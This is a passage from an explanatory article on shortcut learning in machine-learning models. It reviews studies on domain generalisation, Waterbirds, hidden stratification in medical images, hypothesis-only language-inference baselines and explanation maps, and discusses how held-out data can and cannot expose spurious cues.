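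They compared 14 algorithms on seven image datasets. For each algorithm and each test domain, they trained models with 20 random combinations of settings and chose among them in three ways. They repeated the study three times, training 58,000 models in all. The table gives accuracy on the unseen domains for ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the training examples.

| Validation data | Assumption | Seven datasets | Colored MNIST | Terra Incognita |
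|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random part of each training domain | The test domain resembles the training domains | 66.6% | 51.5% | 46.1% |
| One training domain at a time, left out of training | All the domains come from one population of domains | 63.2% | 36.7% | 41.4% |
| Part of the test domain | Labelled test-domain data is available | 68.7% | 57.8% | 53.0% |

Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits with colour deliberately added as a cue that predicts the label differently in each domain. Terra Incognita consists of wildlife photographs from cameras at different locations.

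The effect of selection is clearest for invariant risk minimisation, an algorithm meant to find features that predict the label in the same way in every domain. On Colored MNIST, its accuracy averaged 52.0% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings with data from the training domains, and 67.7% when they used data from the test domain. Some candidates from the same search over settings did much better on the new domain, but selecting by training-domain score missed them.

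On four of the seven datasets, though, the choice between training-domain and test-domain validation changed the accuracy of ordinary training by less than half a point. On those four, a validation set from P was a reasonable way to choose settings, even if its score overstated accuracy on the new domain.

Leaving out one training domain at a time gave results 3.4 points worse than a random validation split, although it seems better suited to this problem. It may have done worse because it trains each candidate on fewer domains, and the best settings for fewer domains may not be the best for all of them. The effect could be severe on Colored MNIST, which has only three domains. With one reserved for testing and another for validation, only one remains for training. Colored MNIST accounts for 2.1 of the 3.4 points.

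This does not contradict Leinonen and colleagues, who found that leaving out one source gave better estimates of error on a new source. A biased score can still rank models correctly if it overstates their performance by the same amount, and an unbiased but noisy score can rank them badly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not conclude that validation on the training domains is the right method.

They report that no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point under any selection method. But in their results, an algorithm called CORAL averaged 65.0%, against 63.2% for ordinary training, when they left out one domain at a time. They found no statistically significant improvement over ordinary training.

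Validation on the test domain is not a fair way to report performance on an unseen domain. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used it, they allowed only one score per combination of settings and labelled the results separately. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that information about the test domain can leak into model selection even under their standard protocol, and recommends testing on several domains.

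### When better models are better everywhere

Choosing a model by its held-out score would be safe if models that do better on P also did better on Q. When Recht and colleagues collected new ImageNet pictures, the ranking of models hardly changed. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern in many other settings, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rose together across architectures, hyperparameters, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

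Researchers often plot these accuracies on a stretched scale, which gives more room to differences near 0% and 100%. On this scale, accuracies of 50%, 84% and 97.7% become 0, 1 and 2. "Accuracy on the line" means that the points for different models then lie close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on }P)\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on }Q)$$

Here Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, does the stretching, and *a* is a constant. If *a* is positive, choosing the model with the best score on P is a good way to find the best model on Q.

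The trend can be positive even when accuracy on Q is low and every model uses a shortcut. If every model relies on a cue to the same extent but some also recognise the intended feature better, those models will do better on both distributions. The trend turns negative when models differ mainly in how much they rely on a cue that fails on Q. In Li's example with the reversed cue, the shortcut is 90% accurate on P and 35% accurate on Q, while the intended rule is 77.5% accurate on both.

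Miller and colleagues' results are also compatible with the weak correlations that D'Amour and colleagues found. Suppose accuracy on Q rises one point for each point gained on P, with random scatter of one point around the line. The correlation between the two accuracies is above 0.99 among models whose accuracy on P has a standard deviation of 10 points, but only about 0.11 when that standard deviation is 0.11 points, as it is for the 50 copies of ResNet-50. The held-out score can therefore separate good models from poor ones and still be nearly useless for choosing between candidates with similar scores.

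Miller and colleagues also reported weaker correlations for some corrupted images and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found several real datasets on which accuracy on Q fell as accuracy on P rose. Focusing on accuracy on P could bring diminishing gains on Q, and eventually losses.

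Teney and colleagues point out that the usual way of choosing models can hide this trade-off. If researchers keep only the models with the highest scores on P, they discard the models that would have done best on Q, and their results then contain no evidence of the trade-off. This argument applies to datasets where the trade-off exists, and it does not show how common those datasets are.

### Searching for examples that break the trend

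A test set can also mix examples on which better models do better with examples on which they do worse. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called OODSelect to look for the second group.

1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the same source data and measure each one's accuracy on held-out examples from that source.
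2. Run every model on an out-of-distribution test set and record which examples it gets right.
3. Choose a number of examples, *S*, and search for a subset of about that size on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with accuracy on the source.
4. Measure the correlation again on this subset with models that played no part in the search.

There are far too many subsets to try them all. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore give each of the *d* examples a weight *s*ⱼ between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights gradually to minimise

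$$\text{corr}\left(\text{acc}_P,\text{acc}_Q^{\,s}\right)+\lambda\left(S-\sum_{j=1}^{d}s_j\right)^2$$

The first term is the correlation across models between accuracy on P and weighted accuracy on the test set, both on the stretched scale. The second is a penalty of strength λ that keeps the total weight close to *S*.

For each test set, the table gives the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The researchers considered a negative trend weak if its correlation was above −0.3.

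| Test set | Examples | Largest subset with a negative trend | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new source | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Photographs from a new collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photographs from a new location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
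| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the full set of chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.85. On a selected subset of 40,000, more than half the set, it was −0.97, while random subsets of that size gave about 0.84. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that averaging over unlike examples can produce the positive trend. In their preprint, they wrote that the trend "is often an artifact" of such averaging, but in the published abstract they replaced "is often" with "can be".

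### Could the search create the effect?

A search through so many examples might find a negative trend by chance. Even if better models were more likely to be right on every image, the weaker models in the sample would happen to do better on some images. The fourth step guards against this by checking the trend on separate models, where the same lucky answers would not recur. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to choose each subset, 20% to tune the search and the remaining 20% to measure the correlation.

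Random splitting can put similar models, such as two sizes of the same network, in both groups, so the researchers repeated the test with no architecture family appearing in both. This weakened the negative correlation but did not change their conclusion. Chance in the models' answers is therefore a poor explanation for the large effects.

The final evaluation used new models but the same images the search had selected. The results are good evidence that other models trained on the same source would show the trend on these images. They are weaker evidence that the trend would recur in new patients, because OODSelect gives no rule for deciding which new patients belong to the subset.

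The size of a subset can also be misleading. Suppose we compare a weaker model with a stronger one on a test set of 1,000 images.

| Group | Images | Weaker model correct | Stronger model correct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 140 | 100 | −40 |
| B | 500 | 350 | 375 | +25 |
| C | 300 | 150 | 240 | +90 |
| All | 1,000 | 640 | 715 | +75 |

The stronger model does worse on groups A and B combined, which make up 70% of the images, but it does worse only on group A, which makes up 20%. Similarly, a negative trend on 77% of the chest X-rays does not mean that better models did worse on 77% of patients.

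In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The figures in the table do not establish this, because they use a correlation threshold of −0.3, which is weak enough that the best model on the source could also do well on the subset.

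Wrong labels could produce a real negative trend without any shortcut. If a scan has the wrong label, a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues tried to rule out such problems by checking the examples that models most often got wrong, and generally found correlations near zero.

This control is weaker than it looks. The correlation is exactly 0.00 for the hardest 10 to 1,000 chest X-rays, presumably because every model got all of them wrong, which leaves no variation to correlate. It is between −0.30 and −0.44 for the hardest 2,500 to 10,000.

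Another of their results is evidence against wrong labels as the main explanation. They tested vision-language models, which can classify a picture by matching it to text descriptions, without training on the source data. Among these models, accuracy on the source data correlated positively with accuracy on the selected subsets (0.62 to 1.00). If wrong labels were the main cause of the negative trend, it should have appeared in these models too. The trend therefore seems to depend on training on the source data, as it would if a shortcut caused it. But Salaudeen and colleagues caution that the vision-language models may already have been trained on these public datasets.

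The experiments do not identify the shortcuts. In the wildlife photographs, the selected images more often showed partly hidden animals or came from infrared cameras, while the excluded ones resembled the training data. In one large subset of the chest X-rays, 68% of scans had a label for a certain group of conditions around the lungs, compared with 61% of the full set. These differences suggest where to look for shortcuts, but the researchers did not change a suspected cue and measure the effect.

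If a developer cares about average accuracy on Q, a positive trend on the whole test set still supports picking the model with the highest held-out score, but it is not evidence that this model is also best for each group of patients. The developer needs labelled examples from Q or somewhere similar to find out which trend holds.

### Predicting a decline from the training run

Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, looked for warning signs in the training process. Monin trained small convolutional networks to distinguish the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. A coloured pixel in the corner of each training image revealed the correct class. Q contained the same kind of images without the pixel.

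In many runs, accuracy on the two distributions rose together before a large gap opened. Developers who used held-out accuracy on P to decide when to stop training would have no reason to stop before the gap appeared. Monin counted a run as declining when the gap exceeded five percentage points and stayed above that level for most of the next 90 training steps.

At each step, a simple statistical model predicted whether a decline would start within the next 200 steps. The inputs were summaries of the previous 100 steps, including the network's training error, its confidence and the size of the changes to its weights. Half the test cases came shortly before a decline and half were further away from one, so guessing would be right half the time.

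| Information available to the predictor | Accuracy on new runs of the same network | Accuracy on a different kind of network |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training steps so far | 50% | 50% |
| All measurements | 71–74% | 58% |
| Only confidence and related properties of the outputs | 64–67% | 65% |
| Only weights and gradients (the directions in which training changes them) | 63–67% | 38% |

The predictor found some signal in the training process that the number of steps alone did not explain. On runs of the original kind of network that never declined, the version with all measurements raised a false warning in only about 3% of cases. The false-warning rate for the different network is unknown because all of its runs declined.

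These results are consistent with the earlier argument that data from P alone cannot reveal performance on Q. The predictor uses only measurements from P to make a prediction, but Monin used images from Q to label the runs it learned from and to exclude runs that declined too early. The predictor therefore depends on the assumption that a new run will relate to Q in the same way as the earlier runs did.

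If the images in use still contained the coloured pixel, the training runs and the warnings would be exactly the same, but no decline would follow. The warnings are useful only if the developer already has reason to expect the pixel to disappear.

Monin notes that the experiments use small networks and a cue that predicts the label perfectly, and does not claim the method will work for larger models or other changes in the data. To train such a predictor for another task, developers would need labelled examples from the deployment they are worried about. They could also use those examples to measure each candidate model's accuracy directly.

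## Finding a shortcut by analysing the same held-out data differently

Developers often have no labelled examples from the deployment distribution. They can still sometimes expose a shortcut with the held-out set they already have, by scoring groups of examples separately instead of only averaging over the whole set, or by withholding part of each input.

### Examples that contradict the cue

Suppose a cue agrees with the label in 9,000 of 10,000 held-out examples and contradicts it in the other 1,000. A model that relies only on the cue scores 90% overall but gets all 1,000 of those examples wrong.

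| Rule | 9,000 examples that agree with the cue | 1,000 examples that contradict it | All 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Intended rule | 77.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |

The average favours the shortcut, but the 1,000 exceptions expose it.

With accuracies for the two groups, a developer can also calculate what would happen if the cue became less reliable. If the cue agrees with the label in a share *q* of cases in use, the expected accuracy is

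$$q\,A_{\text{agree}}+(1-q)\,A_{\text{contradict}}$$

At hospital B, where the cue was right in 35% of cases, this gives an accuracy of 35% for the shortcut and 77.5% for the intended rule. The developer has to supply *q*, so the calculation is consistent with the earlier argument that data from P alone cannot reveal the error on Q. It also assumes that cases within each group are otherwise the same in use as in the held-out set.

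The test set must contain enough exceptions to measure. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 exceptions give a margin of error of about 4 points. If the cue agreed with the label 99% of the time, the same test set would have 100 exceptions and a margin of 14 points. At 99.9%, it would have 10 exceptions and a margin of 43 points, which is almost useless. In the COVID-19 datasets that DeGrave and colleagues assembled, a scan's source determined its label exactly, so there were no exceptions.

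### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, controlled the background cue by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds to make a dataset called Waterbirds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or lake and 5% in front of a forest. For landbirds the proportions are reversed.

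Label and background together define four groups. A model's worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. Sagawa and colleagues measured this on Waterbirds and two existing datasets: CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and MultiNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| Dataset | Label | Cue | Smallest group in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
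|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 56 of 4,795 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The Waterbirds test set has half of each class on each background, because a random set of 1,000 images would contain only about 12 waterbirds on land, too few for a useful estimate. The average is then calculated by weighting the four groups by their training proportions. This design was possible because the dataset's creators made the images themselves. MultiNLI was split randomly, but with 30% of the examples in the test set so that even the rarest group had several hundred.

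Worst-group accuracy has a simple interpretation. Suppose the deployment distribution mixes the same groups in unknown proportions *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, and the model's accuracy on group *g* is *A*₉ in each place. A weighted average cannot be lower than its smallest component, so

$$\min_{q}\sum_{g}q_g A_g=\min_g A_g$$

The worst-group accuracy is therefore the lowest accuracy that any mixture of these groups could produce.

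This no longer holds if the makeup of the groups changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds. One method that had slightly outperformed the paper's own method on the original test saw its worst-group accuracy fall by about 34.7% after the change.

The low score on the rare group in Waterbirds probably reflects the rule that ordinary training produced, rather than harder images. In other training runs, Sagawa and colleagues trained the same network in two ways, both with a heavy ridge penalty. Ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 95.7% but a worst-group accuracy of 21.3%. When they instead trained the network to minimise its error on whichever group it was doing worst on, worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6%, and the average was 96.6%. The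 images evidently contained enough information to classify most of the rare group correctly.

Without the heavy penalty, the network classified all 56 training images of waterbirds on land correctly. It could not have done so from the background alone, and probably memorised many of them. A model can therefore use a shortcut for most examples and overfit by memorising the exceptions. If waterbirds on land were the worst group at test time, their overfitting gap was 40 points. But this group has a weight of only about 1.2% in the average error, so the gap would add about half a point to it.

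### Subgroups that nobody has labelled

Sagawa and colleagues knew the background of every image, but in medical datasets one label often covers several visibly different conditions that nobody has recorded separately. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, call this hidden stratification and compare three ways to find the subgroups.

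In the first method, an expert lists the important subgroups in advance and labels the test set by subgroup. A network for detecting hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of fractures overall. A radiologist's labels for the types of fracture showed that the network found only 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of fractures in the neck of the femur. These gaps need not come from a shortcut, since subtle fractures are harder to see. The expert may also miss an important subgroup.

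Another way to find a shortcut is to look for a pattern in the model's mistakes. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained to detect pneumothorax in the NIH chest X-rays. Many of the cases it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether a drain was visible.

The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the cases had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected patients who had already been treated. The network was worse at detecting untreated pneumothorax, which can be fatal.

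These three AUCs are not quite consistent, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If each used the same scans without pneumothorax for comparison, the overall AUC should be the weighted average of the other two, or about 0.91. The gap alone also does not prove that the network used the drains, because doctors may be more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, which is easier to see. Still, this result is much stronger evidence than Zech and colleagues' earlier observation that tubes were common in these scans, because it connects the tubes to the network's errors.

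The third approach uses an algorithm to group the test images by the features the network computes from them, then looks for groups with high error rates. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on the pneumothorax cases. Drains were visible in 17% of cases in a high-error group and 84% in a low-error group. A radiologist looking at the two groups would have had a good chance of noticing the difference. On a dataset of bone and joint X-rays, though, the algorithm did not separate the known subgroups.

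*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that such searches can fail because training encourages a network to ignore variations that do not help with its task, so its features may not separate the images by those variations. The more usual method, dividing scans by recorded attributes such as age or sex, misses anything the hospital did not record. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that the attributes most readily available to developers do not always match the failures that matter clinically.

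Measuring a shortcut by subgroup therefore requires someone to suspect the cue, label it and have enough examples that break the usual pattern. The labels need not be perfect. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a model on CelebA to do well on its worst group, they tried replacing the gender labels with labels for wearing lipstick and four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the gender labels and 37.8% with ordinary training. They used the imperfect labels for training, not testing, but the result suggests that a close proxy for the cue can be enough.

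### Removing the intended evidence

A partial-input test can find a cue even when the cue matches the label in every example. The developer removes the evidence the task is supposed to require, trains a new model on what is left, and scores it on held-out examples with the same evidence removed.

Let *C* be the part of the input that remains and *Y* the label. If *C* carries no information about *Y*, no rule *g* can do better than always guessing the most common label:

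$$\max_g \Pr\left(g(C)=Y\right)=\max_y \Pr(Y=y)$$

If the new model clearly beats that guess on held-out data, the remaining input must contain some information about the label. An ordinary random split works well for this test. In the stars and moons example, a model that received only the position of each object would score 100% on a random split, and its developers would know that shape was not needed to predict the label.

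The best-known partial-input tests are for natural language inference, the task in MultiNLI. A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether, given the premise, the hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or is definitely false (contradiction). To create SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

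In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier to predict how two sentences relate from the words and pairs of adjacent words in only one of them, the hypothesis. This should be impossible, but the classifier was 67.0% accurate on SNLI, where always guessing the most common label would score 34.3%. On the two MultiNLI test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for guessing.

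The crowd workers' habits explain much of this. They often wrote a contradiction by adding a negation such as "nobody" or "never", or by describing the subject as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For entailments, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal" and "beach" with "outdoors". They made neutral sentences by adding a detail or purpose the caption did not mention. Length also helped predict the label, since the median neutral hypothesis had 9 words or punctuation marks, while 60% of the entailed ones had 7 or fewer.

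Some of these habits may come from the instructions. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the example entailment in the guidelines was "There are animals outdoors", and the example neutral sentence included the added phrase "to catch a stick". Even the most informative words appeared in only a small share of the hypotheses, so removing a few such words would not have solved the problem.

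*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak et al., 2018) reports a similar test on ten datasets. The hypothesis-only model beat always predicting the most common label on six of them, including SNLI, where it scored 69.0%. Its largest gains over that baseline were on SNLI and MultiNLI, where crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. But cues can also enter a dataset when nobody writes the sentences by hand. On a dataset that researchers generated automatically from existing annotations, the model scored 86.6%, compared with 65.4% for the baseline and 80.6% for the best published system.

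*Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) points out that a successful test does not identify the cue. Some clues in a hypothesis may also be legitimate. Poliak and colleagues allow that a model might use background knowledge about the world, which could be part of understanding language. They are more concerned about statistical quirks of the dataset.

### Training on the test set

Benchmarks for models that combine images and text often include only a test set. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, suggest that benchmark designers cross-validate a text-only model on the test questions before release. They tried this with a language model and five random folds of questions, without showing it the images or videos.

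They compared each result with the same model's score before this training, which reflects what it had already learned. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability the model gives to the correct option. For numerical questions, it depends on how close the answer is to the correct value.

| Benchmark | Score before training | Score after training on the other folds | Gain |
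|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (chosen to require images) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME (videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (images and specialist knowledge) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench generate their questions from templates, and the answers follow strong patterns. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". When CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 questions that include one.

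Cross-validation failed to expose a shortcut in the earlier examples because the models received both the cue and the intended evidence, so a high score could come from either. Here the intended evidence is missing, so the gain has to come from patterns in the text. The way questions are split into folds can still affect the estimate, because several questions may concern the same room. Keeping all the questions about a room in one fold reduced the gain on VSI-Bench only slightly, from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

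GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without seeing the images, yet training on the other folds barely improved the text-only model's score. Success on MMMU without the images therefore seems to come mostly from knowledge learned before this training.

Brown, Yang and colleagues also trained a video model on 10,000 new questions about other rooms, made with the VSI-Bench templates. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points when it could see the videos and by 18.8 when it could not, so most of the apparent improvement in spatial understanding did not depend on seeing the videos.

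They then removed the 54% of VSI-Bench questions whose answers were easiest to predict. The video model's score without video dropped from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with video dropped less, from 57.1 to 48.7. They did not repeat the text-only cross-validation on the remaining questions, so these may still contain learnable patterns. Removing questions can also create new patterns. For example, Gururangan and colleagues note that deleting all contradictions that contain "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, making it a cue for those labels.

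### When a partial-input test finds nothing

A dataset can contain cues even when a partial-input model does no better than guessing. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) construct an example in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They add one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and another to the hypothesis (B, D or F), and each pair of code words determines the label.

| Premise | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
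|---|---|---|---|
| Has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| Has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word appears with all three labels equally often. If the dataset consists only of these nine pairs, a model that sees just one part of the input cannot do better than chance. But a model that sees both parts can look up the answer without understanding either sentence.

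Something similar happens in real data. Feng and colleagues trained a classifier on the SNLI hypotheses, and it scored 70.1%. When they added the last noun of each premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%. The gain equals 15% of the examples the first classifier got wrong. In one case, the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying, and the added noun was "camera". The second classifier correctly chose contradiction, probably because children near a camera in the training captions tend to be smiling.

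The noun "camera" alone is not enough to tell what the boy is doing, though people do smile for photographs, so it is debatable whether the word is a misleading cue. A test that used only the hypotheses could not have found this pattern.

### From an available cue to a shortcut

A successful partial-input test shows that a cue is available, but a model that receives the full input may not use it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes this distinction, and *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) reports that Srikanth and Rudinger asked in 2022 whether language inference models use such cues when given the full input. They proposed changing the inputs to find out, which the next section covers.

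Gururangan and colleagues used the original test data to check whether models relied on the shortcut. They called a test example "easy" if their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled it correctly and "hard" if it had not, then tested three leading models that read both sentences. On SNLI, these models scored 92.4% to 93.4% on the easy examples and 69.4% to 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that the models relied heavily on the crowd workers' habits.

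The drop is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't establish how much the models relied on the cues. A model that followed the same rule as the hypothesis-only classifier would score 0% on the hard examples, because those are the ones the classifier gets wrong. The three models got about 70% of them right, so they must have used other information as well. Some hard examples may also be difficult for any reader or have doubtful labels, which would lower the scores even without a shortcut.

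### Explanation maps

A developer can keep the same test and examine how the model uses its input, for example with explanation maps such as the saliency maps in the COVID-19 study. A well-known map showed that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

Shortcut learning is usually compared to the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recounts, Hans was reading the questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see a face. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) named models with the same fault after the horse in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Their study is one of several that made explanation methods seem effective at detecting shortcuts.

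Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether these methods work when the inspector does not know what to look for. They added a cue to one class of training images, such as a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children before puberty. The other cues were stripes and a blurred background. To confirm that a model used a cue, they added the cue to images that the model had placed in other classes, and counted the model as reliant if it then moved more than 85% of them to the cue's class.

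Maps could reveal a tag or stripes if the inspector knew about the cue and looked at images that contained it. They were less effective for the blurred background. When the inspector did not know about the cue and saw only images without it, explanations from a model that relied on the cue were too similar to those from a normal model to show whether the model was faulty. Maps also produced false alarms, in which normal models appeared to rely on a cue.

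The comparison on images without the cue is a harder test than a typical inspection of held-out data, because a developer who views a random sample will see a tag that appears in most images of a class. But the developer still has to recognise that the highlighted area matters, which is easier for a tag than for a blurred background.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, usually with explanations, and rated whether they would recommend using the model. The researchers warned one group about possible cues. None of the explanation methods helped the unwarned group detect that a model relied on a cue. Even with the warning, only one method helped, and only for visible cues. That method measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user affects the output, so the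 user has to name the suspected cue first.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) makes the more optimistic argument that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues, and proposes a common measure for comparing methods on this task. Given this disagreement, maps are useful for suggesting possible shortcuts, but a map that looks reasonable is weak evidence that a model has none.

### Changing how strongly a model encodes an attribute

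Researchers can also check what information a model's internal features contain. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict an attribute such as a patient's sex from those features. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical imaging, notes that such probes can often recover sensitive attributes. But a model may encode an attribute without using it in its diagnoses.

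Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, vary how strongly a model encodes the attribute. They use multitask learning to train networks to predict both the disease and the attribute, changing how much the attribute task influences each network's training. They can then compare the networks to see whether the performance gap between patient groups also changes.

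If the difference grows as the encoding becomes stronger, the model is probably using the attribute as a shortcut. If it stays the same, something else may be the cause, such as poorer images or labels for one group. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues applied the test to tasks in radiology and dermatology and found cases where a shortcut did not cause the unequal performance. A low score for a subgroup is therefore a reason to investigate but does not by itself prove that a model uses a shortcut.

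The results are harder to interpret when the attribute is medically relevant. Age, for example, affects the risk of many diseases, so a good diagnostic model might reasonably use signs of it. The test also covers only attributes that someone has chosen and recorded, so it would miss a model's reliance on a metal token that nobody had noticed.

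## Test sets built to separate the cue from the label

A held-out set may contain too few exceptions to reveal a shortcut, so testers often build a set that contains more of them. Suppose *s* is the shortcut and *g* is the intended rule. They make the same errors wherever they give the same answer, so their error rates on *n* test examples can differ by no more than the share of examples on which they disagree:

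$$\left|\hat{R}(s)-\hat{R}(g)\right|\leq\frac{\text{number of examples where } s(x_i)\neq g(x_i)}{n}$$

In a random split of the stars and moons images, the cue and the label disagree in none of the test images. If a tester raises that share to one half, the accuracy of a model that uses the cue and one that uses shape can differ by up to 50 percentage points.

D'Amour and colleagues use the term "stress test" for an evaluation on inputs chosen to check a specific behaviour the model should have. They describe three types. Stratified evaluations score subgroups of an ordinary test set separately, as Sagawa and colleagues did with Waterbirds. Shifted evaluations measure average performance on data that differs from P in a chosen way, for example because testers altered the inputs, collected them by another method or used a different instrument. Contrastive evaluations compare a model's answers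 on matched versions of the same input. According to *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), researchers have applied such tests to medical imaging, language inference and clinical prediction.

### Changing how often the cue is right

The easiest shifted test to build reuses existing data and changes only how often the cue matches the label. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, did this with three image collections. They selected training images so that a cue matched the label in 95% of them. In the chest X-rays, for example, most patients with fluid around the lungs were men and most patients without it were women.

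Each collection has three test sets. The original set is the collection's own. In the balanced set, the cue carries no information about the label. In the inverted set, the cue points to the wrong label in 95% of cases. The table gives AUCs for ordinary training and for training that repeated the rare combinations of cue and label more often.

| Task | Cue | Training | Original | Balanced | Inverted |
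|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0–4 or 5–9 | Thin or thick strokes | Ordinary | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| | | Rebalanced | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Patient's sex | Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| | | Rebalanced | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Deposits under the retina | Artificial image filter | Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| | | Rebalanced | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

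The rebalanced networks learned from the same collections and did much better on the inverted sets, so those images cannot simply be too hard to classify. The size of the drop for the retinal scans is uncertain because the AUC of 0.74 has a standard deviation of 0.15 over five training runs.

The original retinal test set contains no filtered images, and the ordinary network had an AUC of 0.99 on it. A cue that is absent from every image cannot affect how the network ranks them, so a network that relies on the cue can still have an excellent AUC. Removing a cue from the test set may therefore fail to expose a shortcut that would show up if the cue were paired with the wrong label.

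None of the three test sets has the same mix as the training data, but the X-ray results allow a rough estimate of the in-distribution score. The AUC is based on pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. Sex favours the correct ranking in some pairs, the wrong ranking in others, and neither when both patients are the same sex. The balanced and inverted sets contain these three kinds of pair in different proportions. If disease and sex are each split evenly in both sets, and the network does at least as well when the cue helps as when it is neutral, its AUC on fresh scans with the training mix would be between 0.92 and 0.99. It would rank only about 41% of pairs correctly when sex favours the wrong ranking.

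A rule that used only the patient's sex would have an AUC of 0.95 on the training mix, 0.50 on the balanced set and 0.05 on the inverted set. The network's AUCs of 0.79 and 0.46 on the last two sets show that it also used real signs of disease.

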